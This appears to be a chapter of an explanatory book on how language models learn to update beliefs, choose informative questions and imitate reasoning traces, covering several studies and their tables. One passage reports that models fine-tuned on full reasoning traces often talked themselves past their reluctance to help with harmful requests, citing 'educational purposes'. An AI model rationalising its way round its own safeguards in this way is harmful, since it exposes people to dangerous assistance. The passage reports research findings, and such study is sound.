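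How the model arrives at its beliefs is less clear. A Bayesian can revise her beliefs after every choice and forget the details, or remember every choice and do a single calculation at the end, and she will get the same answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the information flow inside the Bayes-trained Gemma so that only one of these methods could work. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only combine everything at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only update step by step. The model probably relies more on looking back over the whole conversation, but neither method fully describes what it does.

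### Hypotheses that nobody listed

Copying a Bayesian program taught these models something about revising beliefs, at least beliefs about customers. But Qiu and colleagues had already done most of the scientific work. They decided which four features could matter and which weights were possible, and they gave the Bayesian Assistant the exact link between weights and choices, so it never had to think of a hypothesis.

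Bayes' rule cannot supply a missing hypothesis. A hypothesis that is not on the list effectively has a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Suppose a customer wants to arrive in daylight, and arrival time is not among the features. The program will spread its probability over preferences that are all wrong. If her choices rule them all out, the formula gives 0/0. That shows the list is wrong but not how to fix it. Similarly, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the early nineteenth century, no amount of evidence could raise the probability of an eighth planet until somebody had suggested one. Deutsch makes this objection to Bayesian updating, and these experiments do not answer it.

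The web shopping task is a little closer to the scientist's problem, because the students had no fixed list of features and had to notice for themselves that a shopper kept choosing machine-washable shirts. But the product descriptions already mentioned the relevant features, and picking one out is easier than coming up with the idea of an unseen planet.

The choice of hypotheses also affects whether a model appears to reason badly. In Sun and colleagues' tables, the true probability of an outcome depended on how many features a case had, not which ones. The models had to guess this from the data. When Sun and colleagues scored them against a rule in which it mattered which features were present, the models' beliefs looked more accurate. Some of the apparently poor updating may have been competent updating with different hypotheses.

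The students also could not influence the evidence they received. The customer revealed the preferred flight in every round, whatever the assistant recommended, so the assistant could not learn more by choosing its recommendation cleverly or by asking a question.

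## Learning which question to ask next

Some of the customers' choices in the flight experiment revealed more than others. If three flights differ only in price, the customer's pick is direct evidence of how much she cares about price. Qiu and colleagues found that training made Gemma sensitive to how informative a set of flights was. Scientists can go further and choose the more informative experiment. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a language model to copy a program that chooses its own questions and then updates its beliefs based on the answers.

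### How much a question should tell you

The program chooses each question by its expected information gain, an idea that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If something has possible values with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. For a question $a$ with answer $y$, the expected information gain is

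$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H[p(y \mid a)] - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, H[p(y \mid \theta, a)].$$

The term before the minus sign measures how unsure the asker is of the answer. The term after it measures how unsure she would still be if she knew which hypothesis $\theta$ was true, averaged over the hypotheses. Subtracting it removes the uncertainty that comes only from noise. If the person answering flips a coin, both terms are 1, so the question's value is 0.

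Suppose a mechanic knows that exactly one of eight fuses has blown, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Her tester reliably shows whether the blown fuse is among those she connects, so the noise term is zero. If she connects four fuses, yes and no are equally likely, and the gain is

$$-\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12\right) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If she connects one, the gain is

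$$-\left(\tfrac18\log_2\tfrac18 + \tfrac78\log_2\tfrac78\right) \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

By halving the possibilities each time, she always finds the fuse in three tests. Testing fuses one by one takes 4.4 tests on average.

A question has zero gain if the asker already knows the answer. As Li and colleagues point out, the rule therefore works against the habit Jhaveri and colleagues found in language models of proposing triples that fit their guess. A triple that fits the guess is still worth testing if some rival rule excludes it, so the rule doesn't simply favour triples that break the guess.

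But the player has to have thought of that rival, because expected information gain, like Bayes' rule, depends on a list of hypotheses. The program also looks only one question ahead, and it gives equal weight to all information about the hidden facts, even information that doesn't affect its final decision.

### Three guessing games

Li and colleagues used three games from the Multi-Turn Puzzles benchmark. In the circuit game, three hidden circuits each turn three binary inputs into one output. The player knows how many AND, OR and NOT gates the circuits contain in total, but not how they are wired. Each query reveals one circuit's output for one set of inputs. The player can make 18 of the 24 possible queries and must then state all 24 outputs, so it has to deduce at least six. Depending on the gates, there are between 252 and 3,924 possible combinations of circuits. The teacher keeps a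 probability for each combination and settles on the right one after 11 queries on average, compared with about 17 if it chooses queries at random.

In the film game, a simulated user has a hidden weight for each of eight film attributes. The player asks ten questions of the form "Would you prefer watching A over B?" about films the user has seen, then recommends one of 40 unseen films. The score is 100 for the user's favourite and 0 for the least favourite, so random picks average 50. The teacher, whose belief is only approximate in this game, recommends the favourite 41 per cent of the time. A slower program with a nearly exact belief does so 56 per cent of the time.

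The word game resembles Wordle. The secret is one of 40 five-letter words, and coloured feedback shows which letters of each guess are right. An unsolved game counts as 40 attempts.

The teacher played several thousand practice games of each kind, and none of their hidden answers appeared in the test. Li and colleagues then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Some copies learned only the teacher's questions and final decisions, while others also learned to write down the teacher's belief before each move. The table shows the results on the test games.

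| | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit games solved | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Favourite film recommended | 0.032 | 0.085 | 0.345 | 0.410 |
| Film score | 50.4 | 60.4 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| Attempts per word game | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The untrained model is a weak baseline, so some of the improvement is just learning to follow the rules. In the film game, all of its questions broke the format rules, so it got no information about the user and could do no better than pick at random. In the word game, it spent about three-quarters of its turns on invalid or repeated guesses.

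Li and colleagues also compare their students with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the benchmark's reported results. Gemini got 39.8 per cent of individual circuits right and scored 84.3 on films, while the students with written beliefs got 97.4 per cent of circuits right and scored 90.0 on films. But Gemini played without practice and with different prompts, and it is no longer a leading model.

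### Did the students learn to ask?

The circuit game provides the best evidence that the students learned which question to ask next. Given what it had found out so far, the action-only student chose a query with the highest possible information gain 95 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the teacher and 24 per cent for the untrained model. A student that copied a teacher with random queries did so only 31 per cent of the time. It solved half of its games, while the action-only student solved 92 per cent.

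Li and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, as a teacher. It solved only 0.2 per cent of its practice circuit games, and its student solved none of the test games. Yet this student had the lowest loss of any action-only circuit student (0.016, compared with 0.061 for the student of the Bayesian program), because its teacher's moves were easy to predict.

In the circuit games, the student may have learned good sequences of queries for three familiar lists of circuits rather than a general way of dividing up possibilities. The particular circuits in the test games were new, but the practice and test games used the same three sets of gates and therefore the same lists of possible circuits.

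The other games are weaker evidence of learning to ask. In the film game, the student with written beliefs repeated an earlier question on 30 per cent of its turns, compared with 6 per cent for the teacher. These repeats were wasted because the user always gives the same answer. In the word game, the untrained model's guesses already narrowed the possibilities to a single word within three attempts in 80 per cent of games. But it didn't use the feedback, so most of the improvement must have come from learning to keep track of the answers.

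### Copying beliefs as well as actions

The action-only film student gathered useful information but couldn't turn it into a choice. When Li and colleagues had a Bayesian program make the recommendation from the student's own questions, it picked the favourite 30.5 per cent of the time. Better questions alone would not have been enough. Given the teacher's ten questions and answers, the student still recommended the favourite only 8.5 per cent of the time.

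To make that choice, the player has to estimate eight weights from ten answers and then score 40 films. The action-only student had to name a film immediately. The other student first wrote out its estimates of the weights and a score for every film, and in about 98 per cent of games it recommended the film it had scored highest.

The action-only word student had a similar problem. It failed to solve 155 of 400 games, and in 150 of these its guesses had already ruled out every word but the secret. The student with written beliefs copied out the feedback letter by letter, checked each remaining word against it and listed those that still fit.

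The circuit game is an exception because the answers to the queries are part of the final answer. After 18 different queries, the student can copy 18 of the 24 outputs from the conversation and only has to deduce the other six. Writing down beliefs therefore added almost nothing for the best circuit student, but it raised the success rate of a student that had learned from a program with exact Bayesian beliefs from 0.64 to 0.84.

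Oddly, the circuit student trained by this more exact teacher did worse than the approximate teacher's student, which had scored 0.92 without written beliefs. Li and colleagues suggest that the exact teacher's choices between equally good queries were harder to predict, but they trained only one student in each condition, so some of the gap may be chance. The word game gives an idea of how much chance matters, because the exact and approximate teachers made identical guesses there and their students trained on identical games. The two action-only students still averaged 15.4 and 19.2 attempts. With written beliefs, both averages fell to between 3 and 3.4, a much larger change than the gap between the two students.

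The student also has to be able to work out the belief it writes down. In an earlier version of the word game, the student listed the surviving words without spelling them or checking them one by one. Its list was right on only 2 of 98 second turns, and it averaged 31.9 attempts, about as many as the untrained model. This is probably because Llama processes text in chunks of several letters, so its input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. Li and colleagues thus use "belief" to cover much of the working that leads to the belief and from there to the decision, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the belief itself.

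Adding beliefs had helped Gemma much less in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, probably because choosing among three flights takes less calculation than choosing among 40 films. But even in the flight task, good beliefs did not guarantee good recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no significant link, case by case, between how accurately a probe could read the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs from a model and how closely the model's recommendation matched the Assistant's.

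### Training on two games and testing on the third

Li and colleagues also tested whether their students had learned something general about asking questions. For each pair of the three kinds of game, they trained a student on 1,800 practice games of each kind and tested it on the remaining kind. They gave every game the same outer format so that an unfamiliar format would not cause failures, and the students followed it on at least 99 per cent of turns.

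| Test game | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other two games | Trained on this game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Games solved | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.920 |
| Circuits | Queries identified the circuits | 0.457 | 0.047 | 0.997 |
| Words | Attempts | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |
| Films | Favourite recommended | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.345 |

None of the students beat the untrained model's success rate at the unfamiliar game by more than chance could explain. The average film score rose from 40.5 to 48.2, still slightly below random picking. Training hurt performance on circuits. The untrained model's queries contained enough information to identify the circuits in 46 per cent of games, compared with only 5 per cent for the trained student's.

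Every student learned to play the two games it had practised, though not always as well as a specialist. They had trouble with the third partly because of its length. Once a circuit or word game ran longer than the practice games, the students repeated themselves on 39 per cent of turns in the circuit game and 50 per cent in the word game.

Li and colleagues tested whether the students had grasped the idea of an informative question but couldn't apply it while playing an unfamiliar game. They trained new students to play two games and to rank eight possible questions by expected information gain. They scored each student's top choice from 0 for the best question to 1 for the worst, so random choices averaged between 0.42 and 0.45. The students scored between 0.001 and 0.235 on the games they had practised. On unfamiliar circuits they scored 0.51, worse than the untrained model's 0.46 and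 worse than chance. No student beat both the untrained model and a control trained on scrambled rankings.

This test was of little use for the film and word games, because even students that had learned to play them ranked questions about as well as chance. Better rankings were possible in the circuit game, where the student seems to have used a shortcut learned from the other games. On average, its first query set 2.47 of the three inputs to one, while the best query set 1.40. Li and colleagues suggest that it preferred questions with a lot of content, which work well as first questions in the film and word games but not in the circuit game.

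### Why the flight students transferred

The flight students, in contrast, applied what they had learned to hotels and, to a lesser extent, to web shopping. They also coped with flights with two to eight features, including features absent from training, such as the number of checked bags. They fell only moderately further behind the Bayesian Assistant as the number of features grew.

One likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues' tasks resemble each other more, since they all involve predicting a customer's next choice. Li and colleagues' games all have hidden facts, questions and a decision, but the hidden facts differ greatly, from an AND gate to a taste in films. No one has tested the flight students on circuits or the film students on hotels.

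Li and colleagues' students also had to choose their questions, which may be harder to transfer than updating on the answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the students also failed to use the answers. In the unfamiliar word game, the student's guesses were only slightly less informative than the untrained model's. The untrained model's guesses were informative enough to usually identify the secret quickly, yet both models needed about 30 attempts.

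Two training games may also be too few. Lampinen and colleagues' network generalized well only after training on a wide variety of causal graphs. But Qiu and colleagues got transfer to similar tasks from flights alone, so transfer doesn't always require many tasks. Li and colleagues leave open whether a broader range of games would help. The fine-tuning method is a less likely cause. Li and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while Qiu and colleagues adjusted the whole model but got similar results when they tried the smaller adjustment.

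Training a student to ask about films and then testing it on hotels would help to separate these explanations. The main obstacle would look like the differences between the three games if the student succeeded, and like choosing questions if it failed. For now, the two experiments together suggest that a small model can learn a procedure from a Bayesian program and apply it to closely related problems, but they don't show that it learns what makes a question informative.

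### Mistakes the teacher never made

Even on the game it had practised, the word student with written beliefs lost 9 of 400 games. In seven of them, it wrongly dropped the secret from its list on the second or third turn, then repeated a single guess until its attempts ran out. In the games it solved, it averaged 2.5 attempts, close to the teacher's 2.3. The nine lost games, at 40 attempts each, raised the overall average to 3.4.

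This is an example of compounding error, which Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed mathematically in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a penalty of at most 1, and a student departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert gets into. The student's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. It can grow with the square of $T$ because a longer task gives the student more chances to make a mistake and more steps on which to be penalised after making one.

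*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. The student makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never gets back on track, it pays for all the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, so the expected extra cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}.$$

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this comes to about 4.9 steps, within the bound of $T^2\varepsilon = 10$. About one run in ten contains a mistake, and such a run loses roughly half its steps. If each mistake spoiled only the step where it happened, the average run would lose $T\varepsilon = 0.1$ steps.

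Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, a way to get closer to the lower figure. The student performs the task, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on these corrections together with the earlier examples, then repeats the cycle. If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the student reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover almost at once, $u$ is about 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1. When a mistake can't be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise finds that access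 to an expert doesn't help in the worst case.

A mistake in the word game is easy to repair because all the feedback is still in the conversation. A teacher that took over could rebuild the list and find the secret in a few more guesses. But the teacher's own list was never wrong, so its games contained no examples of a repair. The student and its twin, which had trained on the same games, dropped the secret from their lists in a total of 15 test games and restored it in only one.

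Li and colleagues trained their students only on the teacher's games. The teacher is a program, so it could easily have corrected the students' games too. Li and colleagues instead propose storing a confidence level with each written belief. The list currently gives the student no indication that a belief might be wrong.

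## Copying worked reasoning step by step

Some teachers, unlike the one in the word game, show their students how to recover from a mistake. Since 2024, developers have released "reasoning models", which write out a long solution, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They often stop partway to check a result or abandon an approach. A student that copies thousands of these traces might acquire the habit of checking its work, which scientists also need, or it might acquire only the phrases that go with the habit, such as "wait, let me think again".

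### Style without competence

Early attempts to copy strong models gave some reason to expect that a model trained on worked reasoning would learn only its phrases. By 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million words and word fragments from ChatGPT's conversations. In blind comparisons, people rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

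The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. Before imitation training, Meta's LLaMA wrote a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT wrote one. Afterwards it did so in 81 per cent, close to the 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. But the largest model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 per cent, and the imitators did not get better at programming or problem-solving. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong.

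Narrower training worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27 per cent, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. A habit of checking may be easier to copy than a large body of facts, so this result doesn't rule out learning such a habit from reasoning traces. But it shows that people can mistake a good imitation of an expert's style for expertise.

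### Corrupting the traces

Training on reasoning traces improved accuracy as well as style. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent, or from 5 to 17 correct answers out of 30.

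To find out which features of the traces mattered, the researchers took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on each version. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Only traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
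| 70 per cent of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the average for the untrained model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps hardly does. The results on digits don't quite support this. If 70 per cent of the digits are replaced at random, and one replacement in ten happens to be correct, the right digit still appears with probability

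$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37,$$

while each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. A student that writes the likeliest digit will therefore still get its sums right. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write nonsense. The student can apparently cope with errors that have no pattern, but a teacher who always made the same mistake would probably do more damage. Similarly, a trace that reaches a wrong answer may consist mostly of sound steps.

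Small differences in the table also mean little, because removing a fifth of phrases such as "wait" gave a lower average score (62.3) than removing all of them.

The damage from shuffling and replacing steps is more informative, because the individual steps remained sensible. These traces lacked the connection between a check and the work it was supposed to check. Over 92 per cent of the responses from students of shuffled traces began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Another student, trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, used such words 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5. Like ChatGPT's imitators, these students had learned the style without the competence. The students of intact traces had learned more than the style, and they didn't need the usual phrases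 to do so.

Some of what the fine-tuned models learned may have been to use existing skills more reliably. Li and colleagues let models that had not been fine-tuned try each olympiad problem many times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, these models did about as well as the fine-tuned models did with one.

### Rewarding the answer

DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to write such traces mainly through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own higher-scoring attempts more probable instead of a teacher's text. A common method, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ receives a reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

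$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem, and only one is right, earning a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right attempt has a weight of 2 and each of the others has a weight of −0.5. Training raises the probability of everything in the right attempt, including useful checks and any pointless digressions. If all five attempts fail, they have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

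This method needs answers that a program can score with little computation, because training takes many attempts. It also needs a model that already does the right thing occasionally. Imitation can help with the second requirement, as Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

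Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of similar size, started out equally poor at the game Countdown. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent. Qwen had checked results and backtracked from dead ends more often from the start. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama to imitate 1,000 Countdown solutions before its reinforcement learning, using solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written with instructions to use particular habits. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama went on to match or outperform Qwen. When they were replaced with empty traces, or with filler text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so length alone did not explain the improvement.

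Llama did equally well when every solution it copied was wrong. A failed Countdown solution can still contain good checks, such as noticing that a result of 1 is not the target of 22. The rewards in later reinforcement learning could also correct bad habits. When Llama copied examples containing four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

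The copied solutions came from the same game as the test. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on more varied material, mathematical web pages that a larger model had rewritten to bring out the same habits. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama again matched Qwen. A control version trained on pages without the habits improved little.

### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed after training. In one task, the player has to make 24 from four playing cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always included the current rule. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 makes 24 under the old rule. Under the new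 rule, the same steps make 33, but (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 makes 24.

The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to turn by compass points and then had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right".

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by imitation, then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the percentage scores under the new rules for the text-only versions of the tasks.

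| Task | After initial training | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games solved | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Correct navigation steps | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The improvement in the card game was small and depended on practice at correcting mistakes. During reinforcement learning, the model could try again after a program marked its equation wrong. Its score under the new rule rose by about half a point with one attempt per game and by six points with ten. The imitation data contained only correct first answers, without reasoning. Chu and colleagues also tried prompts that included failed attempts and the program's feedback, but the model trained by imitation still failed under the new rule. They took this as evidence that the fault lies in imitation rather than the data.

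Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They first reproduced the failure, then gave the student models prompts with a new rule but scored the answers by the old one. Scored this way, Llama-3.1-8B solved 68 per cent of the card games, close to its 71 per cent on games like those in training. It was solving the old game correctly and did not apply the new rule. Every training example had used the same rule, so the examples fitted "a king counts as 10" and "a king counts as whatever the prompt specifies" equally well, just as past sums fit both plus and quus in Kripke's puzzle.

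Lin and colleagues then varied the rules in the training examples, added worked reasoning, or did both. In Sokoban, they varied the rules by replacing "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words defined in the prompt. The table gives Llama's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Cards, familiar values | Cards, new values (11, 12, 13) | Sokoban, familiar commands | Sokoban, new symbols | Sokoban, bigger grid and two boxes |
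|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| Answers, varied rules | 82 | 6 | 91 | 85 | 12 |
| Worked reasoning | 96 | 86 | 99 | 21 | 24 |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 76 | 43 | 10 | 2 |

All but the last row come from imitation with the ordinary loss, so imitation does not have to end in memorising. Varying the rules mostly taught the student to read the prompt, and worked reasoning mostly helped with harder problems. (The new card values are a harder problem as well as a new rule, because they require sums with larger numbers.)

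The table doesn't show that imitation is better than reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the students were copying what another model had learned from rewards. Llama's own reinforcement learning also went badly in Sokoban, where the trained model solved only 43 per cent of the familiar puzzles. On card games with five cards instead of four, that model scored 37 per cent, compared with 23 for the best imitator.

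The dispute has since shifted toward training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation could generalise better than reinforcement learning when given a carefully mixed dataset and the same number of generated solutions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, accepts that imitation generalises less well but tries to close the gap by filtering the training data.

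### From a number game to science questions

Changing the value of a king is a modest test of transfer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models could carry reasoning habits from mathematics into other subjects. The models had not yet been trained as assistants, and the study used about 20,000 examples of each kind. The traces came from Qwen3-32B. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent.

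| Training examples | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics, final write-ups only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Countdown, full traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The Countdown row is the best evidence here that a student can learn a general way of working from traces. The game involves no physics or chemistry, yet practising it improved the science score by almost nine points. Some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since the write-ups alone added four points. The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps, which may be why they did harm. Like most published papers, they also leave out dead ends, so they contain little backtracking to copy.

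The benefit also depended on the model being trained. Countdown traces raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's science score only from 39.7 to 41.6, a smaller gain than write-ups produced. InternLM2.5-20B, which has more parameters but reasons less well, hardly improved at mathematics after training on the traces. When Ren and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the mathematics traces, it gained little or got worse on every test, and it kept writing long responses. They suggest that strong models learn the procedure in a trace, while weak models copy its wordiness. A strong model might also have learned similar procedures in earlier training, in which case the traces would mainly prompt it to use them.

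Even strong student models gave longer responses before they gave more accurate ones. After one pass through the mathematics data, Qwen3-14B had improved little in other subjects and was worse at following instructions, as earlier studies of imitation would predict. After eight passes, it outperformed its original version on those tests, and its responses were shorter again. A researcher who stopped after the first pass would have concluded that imitation doesn't transfer to other subjects.

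Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same model and problems. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests. But the two methods used different amounts of computation, and the model trained by imitation had a stronger model to copy.

Students trained on full traces also complied with harmful requests much more often than students trained on write-ups. In 67 per cent of their responses to such requests, they talked themselves into helping, for instance by deciding that the information was "for educational purposes". The figure was 31 per cent after training on write-ups and 6 per cent before any training. Ren and colleagues think the students had learned to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including their own reluctance.

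### Whether the written check did the checking

A trace is faithful if the reasoning in it produced the answer. The scores so far cannot show whether a trace is faithful because they count only final answers. The models trained on shuffled traces wrote "Wait" with nothing to reconsider and referred to calculations they had never made. They still scored about as well as the untrained model, so their answers probably came from skills they had before training, and many of their written checks probably had no effect on the answers.

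The number of written checks is a poor measure of how much a model checks, because it can also check without writing anything down. Early in reinforcement learning on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without comment, until it reached the target. Since it stopped at the right answer, it was presumably still comparing each result with the target. On many deductions, Vompa and Tammet's networks were almost as accurate when they gave a verdict immediately as when they wrote out the steps.

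A correct step can also lack the reasoning that should support it. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), a model's prompt included a worked example about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers. The example split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. When asked a question about divisibility by 22 that used the same digits, the model correctly concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. According to the paper, the model copied this trick because the two questions looked alike.

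Yet the conclusion is true if the number uses each digit once. Such a number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The sums add up to 36, so their difference is even, and it is at most 26 − 10 = 16. The difference must therefore be zero. Someone who marked only the conclusion would give the model credit for an argument it had not made.

Traces can still help a model reach the right answer. Vompa and Tammet's networks needed written steps for the deepest proofs, and filler text did not help Llama in Countdown. But those results concern the average benefit of writing steps down, and a particular check within a trace may still do nothing. Researchers can test a check by changing a number just before it while the model is writing. A working check should catch the error. They can also delete the check and see whether the model's answer gets worse.

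### Checking a sum and checking a claim

Even a faithful check in Countdown is simpler than most checks in science, because the player only has to compare a result with a number in the question. In the lighter example, a model could recalculate the cancer rate among people who carry lighters, confirm that it is 11.8 per cent, and still recommend a campaign against lighters because it had overlooked smoking.

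A student that has learned to go back over its work may be more likely to notice such a mistake, and the improvement on science questions gives some hope of this. But those questions have known answers, and a model can answer them without deciding what to investigate or what evidence would change its mind. Reinforcement learning could reward good decisions of this kind if a program could recognise them. A program can easily test whether an expression equals 24, but for many research decisions the closest substitute for a known answer is the judgement of other researchers.

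## Learning research judgement from the field's own verdicts

Researchers judge one another's work, and they have left enough records of their verdicts to train a model on. Suppose a team tries out a tutoring program in schools. The first verdict is the outcome of the experiment, such as whether pupils learned more with the program than without it. Reviewers then decide whether a journal should publish the report, and over the following years other researchers cite it or ignore it. The three verdicts can conflict. The program may work even though reviewers found the report dull, and a report with a serious mistake may collect citations from people pointing the mistake out. Researchers have trained models on all three kinds of verdict.

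### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used the outcomes of experiments as labels. Each of their examples describes a research goal and two methods of reaching it, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety rules, and is labelled with the method that worked better. Both methods come from the same paper, because results in different papers may depend on different settings. That paper had to compare them on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and the method that won on more of them counted as better. A language model wrote the descriptions, with instructions to leave out any results, and students corrected the test examples by hand.

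Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had a knowledge cut-off of 1 June 2024, on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the cut-off. The model could look up only related papers published before that date. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. GPT-4.1 got 51 per cent right before fine-tuning and 77 per cent afterwards.

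The model couldn't pass this test just by imitating wording, because the answers were published after its training data ended. It could still have used a shortcut, since a cue that marked the winners in 2023 will probably mark many of them in 2025. For example, authors usually report that their new method beats the old ones, so a model might do well by picking whichever method looks newer.

Wen and colleagues checked for this. The model was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. It slightly favoured longer descriptions, but adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea did not mislead it. They then had a language model suggest other ways in which the ideas the system preferred differed from those it rejected, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when the winner had more of the feature and 69 per cent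 when it did not. For 34 features, including complexity and specialisation, the second figure was below 62 per cent. The system therefore relies partly on some of these features, but no single one explains its success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, improved only from 45 to 54 per cent with the same training, which also suggests that no simple cue identified the winners. Wen and colleagues still say they can't rule out spurious features.

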